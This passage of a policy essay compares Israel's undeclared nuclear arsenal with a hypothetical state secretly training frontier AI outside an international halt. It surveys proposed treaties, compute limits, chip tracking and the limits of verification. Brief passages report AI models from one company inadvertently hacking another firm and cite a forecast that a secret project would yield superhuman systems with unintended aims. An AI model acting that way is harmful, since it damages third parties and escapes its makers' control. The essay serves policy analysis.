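Many members object more to the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm than to Israel's exception. Kimball argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be keeping its Article VI promise on disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement. At the review conference that spring, the five states insisted on removing language that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently.

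The Arab Group itself makes this complaint. Its draft statement for the conference accused the five nuclear-weapon states of acting as if they had permission to keep their weapons indefinitely, and blamed the treaty's failures mainly on a lack of political will among those five and a few others. Governments have also done more about disarmament than about Israel. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely because they had lost patience with the five.

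The argument that the five nuclear-weapon states have hurt the treaty more by failing to disarm than Israel has by staying outside it is right about most of the world. The five promised every other member that they would pursue disarmament, whereas Israel made no such promise and threatens nobody in Latin America or the Pacific. The argument is less persuasive in the Middle East, where Egypt has fought four wars with Israel. Arab governments also see the two complaints as connected, because the United States has kept its own weapons and spent half a century protecting Israel's.

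Like Egypt, Brazil has no Additional Protocol, but its complaint is against the five nuclear-weapon states. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting new restrictions under the NPT until those states made progress on disarmament. If Israel joined the treaty, Egypt would lose its stated reason for refusing tougher inspections, but Brazil would not.

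## What would an undeclared AI holdout be, and how do proposed agreements deal with one?

No international halt on AI training is in force, and the only detailed agreements are researchers' drafts. The idea gained support in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In September, major developers backed a call to slow down from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but policymakers could not agree on a response, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement between the United States and China to slow AI unlikely. Four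 days later the two governments agreed only to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

An AI halt would be an international agreement to stop or cap the training of the most capable AI systems. An undeclared AI holdout would be a state that had not joined the agreement and continued the restricted work without announcing it or showing the results. It would not be violating the agreement, just as Israel does not violate the NPT, which it never joined. A member that did the same work in secret would be a violator.

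### What a halt would restrict

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. A halt would typically cap the size of these training runs, put large collections of chips under inspection and forbid some research.

Progress in AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms (the methods used in training). Computing power is the easiest to count. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but AI chips are expensive physical objects that very few companies can make. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. A government can also estimate a training run's size in advance, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will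 be able to do.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its main decisions.

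The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. This limit is deliberately strict, at about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Members would also have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

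The chip limit follows from the training limit. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would need just over a day.

Other researchers would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set a firm limit on training. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so a state could be a holdout under one proposal without doing anything that another would forbid.

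Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better methods would gradually make any limit on computing ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a task that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ after a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

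The draft is dated in one respect. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves, so a halt could focus on preventing the training of new ones. They warned that once models could do this, a halt would also have to control how people used them. Less than a year later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If so, a holdout might be able to do a good deal of forbidden research with models it already had.

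### Opacity in AI terms

The nearest equivalent to a nuclear test would be releasing or publicly demonstrating a model that the halt would prohibit. Other governments could then examine what the model did, as they can examine the seismic record of an explosion. A declaration would be a government announcing that it had trained such a model. Confirmation would be an official agreeing that outside reports about the model were true.

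A holdout could adapt Israel's pledge and promise not to be the first to introduce superintelligence. Governments could then argue about what "introduce" means, as Warnke and Rabin did, and whether it covers a model that its owner has trained but not released.

A powerful member of the halt could protect the holdout by copying most of what Washington has done for Israel. It would omit the holdout from its public reports on AI programmes, classify what its intelligence agencies learned, and forbid officials to comment. It would also avoid any formal finding that might lead to sanctions.

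Testing is one place where the comparison fails. Without tests, Israel's weapon designers had some doubt about their weapons, but an AI developer can test a model thoroughly on its own computers and keep the results private without losing much confidence in it.

The other difference is that Israel's bomb deters only enemies who believe it exists, whereas an advanced AI could help its owner with weapons design, espionage or scientific research even if no foreigner suspected it. An AI holdout would therefore have less reason than Israel to hint at what it has, and might prefer complete secrecy. But using the system would tend to reveal it, because other governments would notice a run of discoveries or cyberattacks they could not otherwise explain.

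### What the 2025 draft would do to outsiders

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not allow for a tolerated holdout. In a footnote, they credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states but note that Israel, India and Pakistan got the bomb without signing it. They think creating one superintelligence outside the agreement would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they want much tougher rules for outsiders than the NPT's.

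Members would first put pressure on countries outside the agreement by restricting their supplies. They would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states under supervision, but members could end that too. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips would persuade most countries to join.

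If a country went ahead anyway, members would turn to diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on the hardware. A member could act on "credible evidence" that a state was developing superintelligence or was about to begin. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits has that aim, so accusers would not have to prove the holdout's intent.

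Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for these actions. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, so a country outside the agreement would not be held to that promise. It would probably regard a strike on a data centre as an act of war. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments and lawyers dispute that this right covers an attack on a danger that has not yet appeared.

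Their precedents for sabotage and military strikes are Iraq and Iran, both parties to the NPT. For a country outside the treaty, they cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal. None of these cases involves a country that never signed. The relevant examples of that are Israel, India and Pakistan, and the United States eventually came to tolerate the nuclear weapons of all three.

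The draft would make it harder than the NPT does for a member to protect a friendly holdout. Members would have to help with "reasonable measures" against development in outside states, or at least not impede them. A member that sold chips to the holdout without permission would also break the agreement, whereas the United States could sell Israel Phantom jets without violating the NPT. But the draft does not require anyone to punish a holdout, and it only encourages members to look for dangerous work in outside countries. The governing council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a collective response to a country it wanted to protect, though another member could still act alone.

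A state that stays outside an agreement but follows its rules is not a holdout. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets IAEA inspectors in under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, because it makes most of the world's AI chips.

Cutting off chips would work best against a small country that imports them, and the draft assumes that the two largest AI powers have already agreed. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) addresses the earlier problem of getting China to sign. He argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

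### Outsiders as a reason to leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, and expects some countries to stay outside it. These countries would retain a much smaller but real ability to develop advanced AI. He expects members to press them to join and thinks all the important ones probably would, but he plans for the case in which they don't.

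The two proposals differ most over how long a halt should last and how a member could leave.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | Four months |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Extraordinary events that jeopardise a country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| What a departing member must do | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that others may act against it | No comparable duty |

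Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would spend the five years working out the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement or let it end.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal so that members could respond to an outsider that was catching up. In his example, a country that had been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could resume its own training by the time the data centre was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

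This plan assumes that members notice the construction when it starts. If they learned of the site only after it was running, they would still have to wait four months before they could legally respond in kind. An undeclared holdout is the kind of outsider most likely to keep a site hidden until then.

### Finding the work

For members, verification would begin with their own declarations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. They think governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement, but only with strong political support and "some participation from monitored countries". An outside country would not be participating. Under the 2025 draft, the difference would look like this:

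| Source of information | Member | Outside state |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Compulsory, with an update every 90 days | None |
| Inspection of a suspicious site | Access within 24 hours if the United States and China both approve | Only if the government agrees |
| Monitoring inside data centres | Continuous | None |
| People with inside knowledge | Interviews, and legal protection for informants | Informants who make contact, with an offer of asylum |
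| Satellites and other intelligence | Members promise not to interfere | No such promise |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent ways of checking how a country uses large numbers of AI chips: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They believe all six could eventually work, though the technical ones need years of development. Intelligence is the only one they say a government might manage without the other country's cooperation, and they call its effectiveness unclear.

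Intelligence agencies have found undeclared nuclear sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 as an example, and predicts that agencies will search for secret AI work too. But chips are harder to track than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, don't emit radiation that border guards can detect with instruments.

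Large data centres are still conspicuous because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders, mainly using satellites, can find most sites equivalent to about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them. The chances of finding a site fall sharply below that size. If a government tries to hide a site, they think others cannot rule out one equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic and think the agencies can probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100s.

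How much a hidden site would matter depends on the limit an agreement sets. By simple multiplication, 10,000 H100s running for a year would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 300 times the limit in the 2025 draft, but less than a third of the 10²⁷ that the most permissive proposals allow.

Sales records offer some help with countries outside an agreement, because nearly all of them have to buy their chips from somebody else. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. They think members could control newly made chips quite well, since no country could now build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. Chips already in circulation are harder to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that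 smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

Forbidden research would be the hardest thing to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check for it, but most depend on the cooperation of the country being checked. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous ingredients are chips and data centres, and much of the work needs few of them. He expects a legal ban to deter most researchers, and guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That estimate would not apply to a country outside the agreement whose government wanted the research done, because the government would not impose the ban.

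### The Dimona comparison

American intelligence identified Dimona as a nuclear site about two years after construction began, but the restricted visits that followed produced no hard evidence of weapons work.

Inspectors could have the same trouble with a suspicious data centre. They would see at once that it was a data centre, but they might not be able to tell whether it was running a permitted service or training a forbidden model, because the same chips can do both. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous access in member states, with measurements of the chips' activity and checks on what the operators say they are running. A holdout might allow only occasional guided visits, as Israel did, and these would probably reveal even less than the visits to Dimona.

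Outsiders could at least estimate the most computation a data centre could have done from its chips and running time, much as analysts estimate Dimona's plutonium. But plutonium has a fairly predictable military use, whereas the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year as methods improve.

The members of a halt would also have much less time. About six years passed between the American discovery of Dimona and Israel's arrival at the nuclear threshold in late 1966. If a data centre can be built in four months, a holdout could finish a forbidden training run before the members had agreed on what they had found.

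## Would tolerating an AI holdout steady a halt or undermine it?

Tolerating an undeclared AI holdout would probably harm a halt more than tolerating Israel has harmed the NPT. A warhead in storage hurts nobody, whereas an AI system has to run to be useful and can do damage while it runs. The members of a halt could also react to a holdout within weeks, because they would still have their own chips and engineers. Keeping quiet might still be the better policy if, for example, the holdout was far behind or exposing it would start a race.

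Nobody seems to have proposed Israel's opacity as a model for AI, and writers on AI governance who mention Israel do so in passing. Scher and colleagues cite it as a warning in a footnote. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the whole comparison with nuclear non-proliferation because AI is a general-purpose technology. That is a good reason not to copy the NPT's rules, but governments fear rivals and resent favouritism whatever the technology. Israel offers the longest record of how they behave towards a tolerated holdout, so the arguments for and against tolerating one in AI have to draw on that record.

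### The case for tolerance

A defender of tolerance has to show that members could not stop the holdout without consequences they would find unacceptable, that publicity would lead others to resume training, and that the holdout would show some restraint in return for silence.

In 1969 American officials disagreed about whether they could stop Israel, and Nixon never let them try. Stopping an AI holdout would depend mainly on where it got its chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each type of sensitive nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. A country without its own chip industry would therefore be easier to pressure than Israel was,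 though an embargo would not remove the chips it already had. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the need for chips. If an embargo failed, members would have to consider sabotage or force, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. The claim that members could not stop the holdout is therefore plausible for a nuclear-armed country with a large stock of chips, but weak for almost any other country.

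The fear that publicity would lead others to follow is better founded for AI than it was for the bomb. In 1970 Egypt had one small research reactor and could not have matched Israel for many years. The leading members of an AI halt could restart training almost at once. They might also have a legal excuse, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a government leave a treaty after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would be a likely example of such a change. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, on a proposed coordinated slowdown, considers a deal's breakdown a bigger risk than secret projects. If that is right, a government that discovers a small hidden programme has some reason to say nothing.

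But the enforcer would have to keep the secret from the governments whose reaction mattered most. Carnegie and Carson's theory applies only if the enforcer knows more than at least one country that might react. Washington could perhaps hide a friendly country's AI programme from Brazil, but it could hardly hide one from China for long. If Chinese officials learned that the Americans had known all along, they might well conclude that the holdout was working for Washington. The two governments could agree to keep quiet together, as Washington and Moscow in effect did about the Soviet pilots in Korea. But the two countries best able to start a race would then already know about the programme, so their silence would restrain only smaller countries.

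Silence would also secure less restraint from an AI holdout than it did from Israel, because a holdout that promised not to release its models could go on testing and improving them in private. The promise would still have some value, because a developer that publishes a model can't recall the copies other people make. A patron might reasonably stay silent in exchange for that promise, as long as it understood that the holdout was agreeing only not to spread its models.

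### The case against

Members would probably learn of the exception, as newspapers reported Israel's within ten months. An AI project might stay secret somewhat longer because it needs fewer people than Dimona did. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the paper describing DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, and 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5. But a large data centre would be hard to hide, and other governments would be looking for one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a common objection to any slowdown, that the United States could not be sure China was slowing down too. Discovering that a leading member had known about a programme and hidden it would make that objection much harder to answer.

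Resentment would then be more dangerous than it has been under the NPT. Most of that treaty's members never wanted a bomb, but nearly every member of a halt would want what it was giving up, such as faster growth or better medicine, and would be giving up more each year. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that members cannot switch off one another's chips. On that assumption, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. A country that had seen the United States or China excuse a friend could expect cheating to hurt its own reputation less. The NPT kept growing after the news about Israel broke, but its members had little to gain by leaving.

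The tolerated programme might also cause the disaster the halt was meant to prevent. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, an enforcer hides a violation only if it would rather have one violation than several. Any sensible government would prefer one new nuclear power to three. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a second would not add to the danger, and an enforcer would have no reason to accept the first to prevent the second.

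Secrecy could make such an accident more likely. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a secret project would most likely end with superhuman systems whose aims differ from what their makers intended, while the few people in charge believed that nothing was wrong. That may be too pessimistic, since the outcome depends on how hard such systems are to control. But a hidden project would have fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes, and a patron that denied knowing about the project could not easily send outsiders to check it.

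### The conditions that made opacity workable

The United States had leverage over Israel, which depended on American aircraft and aid. A member of an AI halt would be in a weaker position with a holdout, because the 2025 draft would forbid members to sell chips to outsiders without permission. A member that obeyed could threaten the holdout but would have little to offer it. Supplying chips in breach of the rules would give the member plenty of influence, but it would also advance the programme the member was supposed to restrain.

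Nixon could also ask Israel to stay behind a visible line. A promise not to test nuclear weapons limited Israel, and Washington could more or less check that Israel was keeping it. Releasing an AI model is as visible as a nuclear test, but it adds little to what the owner can do with the model. Training the model is the dangerous step, and outsiders may not be able to see it. A patron could set a private limit on the computing power used, but it would need access to the data centre to check. Opacity would also prolong the uncertainty before anyone has AI with general human-level ability. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from this long period of uncertainty, because rivals may misjudge one another.

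Israel's possession of the bomb has done little direct harm, and as far as anyone knows, no Israeli nuclear weapon has ever killed anybody. But AI models can cause trouble without anyone intending it. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner. A holdout that denied having such a model could not warn the victim without revealing that it had one.

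Thieves can also copy a model and leave the original in place, which they can't do with a warhead. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a developer could probably keep out criminal gangs. Companies have presumably improved since then, but a government that tolerated one holdout would also have to consider the risk that someone would steal the holdout's model.

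Israel's arsenal also changes slowly, so an American president who accepted it knew roughly what his successor would be accepting. An AI holdout could advance much faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. If it kept up the recent threefold yearly gain in efficiency, after five years those chips could do what would have taken 243 times as many at the start. It would probably manage less, because under a halt it could borrow fewer ideas from abroad, but a single advance can be large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A patron that tolerated a harmless programme could therefore find two years later that it was protecting a dangerous one.

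The last condition is that Israel loses little by not showing its weapons, though it does lose something. The Algemeiner's *How Israel’s Shift from ‘Deliberate Ambiguity’ to ‘Selective Disclosure’* (2026) argues that Israel's enemies need continuing assurance that its weapons would survive an attack and get through their defences.

An AI holdout would lose even less. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In July Anthropic had been much more open about less dangerous findings, which affected no system in use. Its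 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how its researchers had used a model to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES.

These companies used their discoveries to warn defenders. A holdout could use similar discoveries to read other governments' messages, and they would be more useful if kept secret, because the victims would change their codes if they found out. Britain hid the fact that it had broken the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War until the 1970s for much the same reason.

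The December findings did not stay entirely quiet, because officials had to urge people to replace vulnerable systems, though without explaining what was wrong with them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. But a holdout that meant to exploit a weakness would have no reason to warn anybody. It could easily keep a promise of opacity, so the promise would be worth little to anyone else.

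### The costs recalculated

A more dangerous holdout changes the result of the earlier calculation for nuclear programmes. As before, *V* is the harm from the first programme, *C* the harm from each one that follows, *k* the number that follow, and *h* the chance that exposure works. The assumptions about leaks stay the same, and all the numbers are invented, so the table shows only which assumptions matter.

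| Case | *V* | *C* | *k* | Cost of concealment | Cost of exposure | Exposure is better if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 2(1 − *h*) | 27.5% |
| Dangerous AI holdout | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10.45 | 11(1 − *h*) | 5% |
| Holdout far behind | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.1(1 − *h*) | 50% |
| Exposure starts a race | 10 | 10 | 3 | 20.5 | 40(1 − *h*) | about 49% |

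If the holdout's AI programme is ten times as harmful as each programme that follows it, exposing it is worth trying even with a one-in-ten chance of success. Officials who put the chance at one in five would have kept quiet about Israel's nuclear programme but should expose the AI programme.

The result depends on the ratio between *V* and *C*. If every programme that followed were as dangerous as the holdout's, both would be 10, and with one follower the threshold would return to 27.5 per cent. The case for exposure therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from the holdout and how much from the countries that would react to it, not just on how dangerous AI is. If the holdout is a small country with old chips, and the countries that might react are the United States and China, most of the danger comes from the reaction. The last row shows a milder version, in which three countries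 as dangerous as the holdout resume training.

The case for silence is strongest when the holdout is far behind, but *V* rises as its methods improve, so a government would have to keep repeating the calculation. Exposure is still the better choice, whatever its chance of success, if a leak is likely enough. That means a likelihood above about 86 per cent in the race case and above two-thirds in the other rows.

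The sum also equates concealment with doing nothing, though a government can keep quiet about a programme and still try to stop it, as Israel did in Syria. Members of a halt could quietly cut off chips or sabotage a data centre. If public pressure on the dangerous holdout had a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected loss would be 8.8. Quiet action would do better if its chance of success was above about 16 per cent, assuming that a leak mattered only if the action failed. The high stakes are therefore a better argument against leaving the holdout alone than against keeping quiet about it. In practice, though, a chip embargo needs the help of several governments and companies, and someone would have to tell them the reason for it.

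### Alternatives to silence

Members could openly grant the holdout an exception to keep a programme of limited size, and inspectors would check the limit. India got something like this in 2008, when nuclear suppliers lifted their embargo after it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, keeping the rest for military use. The arrangement would at least let members see what they were tolerating.

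The best objection to tolerating a holdout is that it would reward staying out. Pakistan asked for a deal like India's and did not get one, and every government that had joined an AI halt on ordinary terms would wonder whether it should have waited. The holdout might refuse a deal anyway. War on the Rocks notes that inspection can reveal secrets along with compliance, and that rivals have less reason for restraint when the winner of a race might gain a lasting monopoly than under the rough parity behind some nuclear agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about protecting secrets. He thinks governments could accept chip inspections if researchers first developed methods that protected private data, and he observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

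The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved, and each reduction would require agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that bodies that rely on consensus can become gridlocked, citing the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls.

A second possibility is a private assurance that expires. The holdout would promise its patron to stay below a certain level for, say, two years, and the patron would promise silence for the same period. This would correct a weakness of the 1969 understanding, which had no known end date and which nobody had to renew in public.

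Nobody outside could enforce the deadline, however, because only the two governments would know about it. Israel made Nixon one such promise, that it would have no operational missiles for at least three years. It is thought to have deployed the Jericho in about 1973, so the promise seems to have only delayed the missile. Finke argues that if a whole halt has a fixed time limit, developers can spend the waiting period preparing to go faster afterwards. A holdout could do the same, and at the deadline its patron would face a stronger programme and have a longer cover-up to explain.

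Governments could also try to avoid having a holdout by agreeing that the halt would begin only once a list of named countries had joined. Baker writes that countries outside an AI agreement would have to be cautious enough, far enough behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked from doing harm. By that test, the list would need to include any country that met none of these descriptions.

But each named country would get a veto. Missing ratifications have kept the nuclear test ban from taking effect for thirty years, and AI developers would keep training during such a wait. The NPT required ratification by only the three depositaries and forty other governments, so it took effect in 1970 without several countries that had active nuclear programmes, which left it weak at first. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, in a passage reprinted by the history site Bunk, compares the early treaty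 to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

A compromise would let the United States and China begin the halt at once and give the other named countries a deadline to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by those two alone would last until the next-closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. That would leave some time to persuade the others, although a country that expected to be courted might hold out for better terms. If a country still refused at the deadline, the members would have to stop it, tolerate it or give up the halt.
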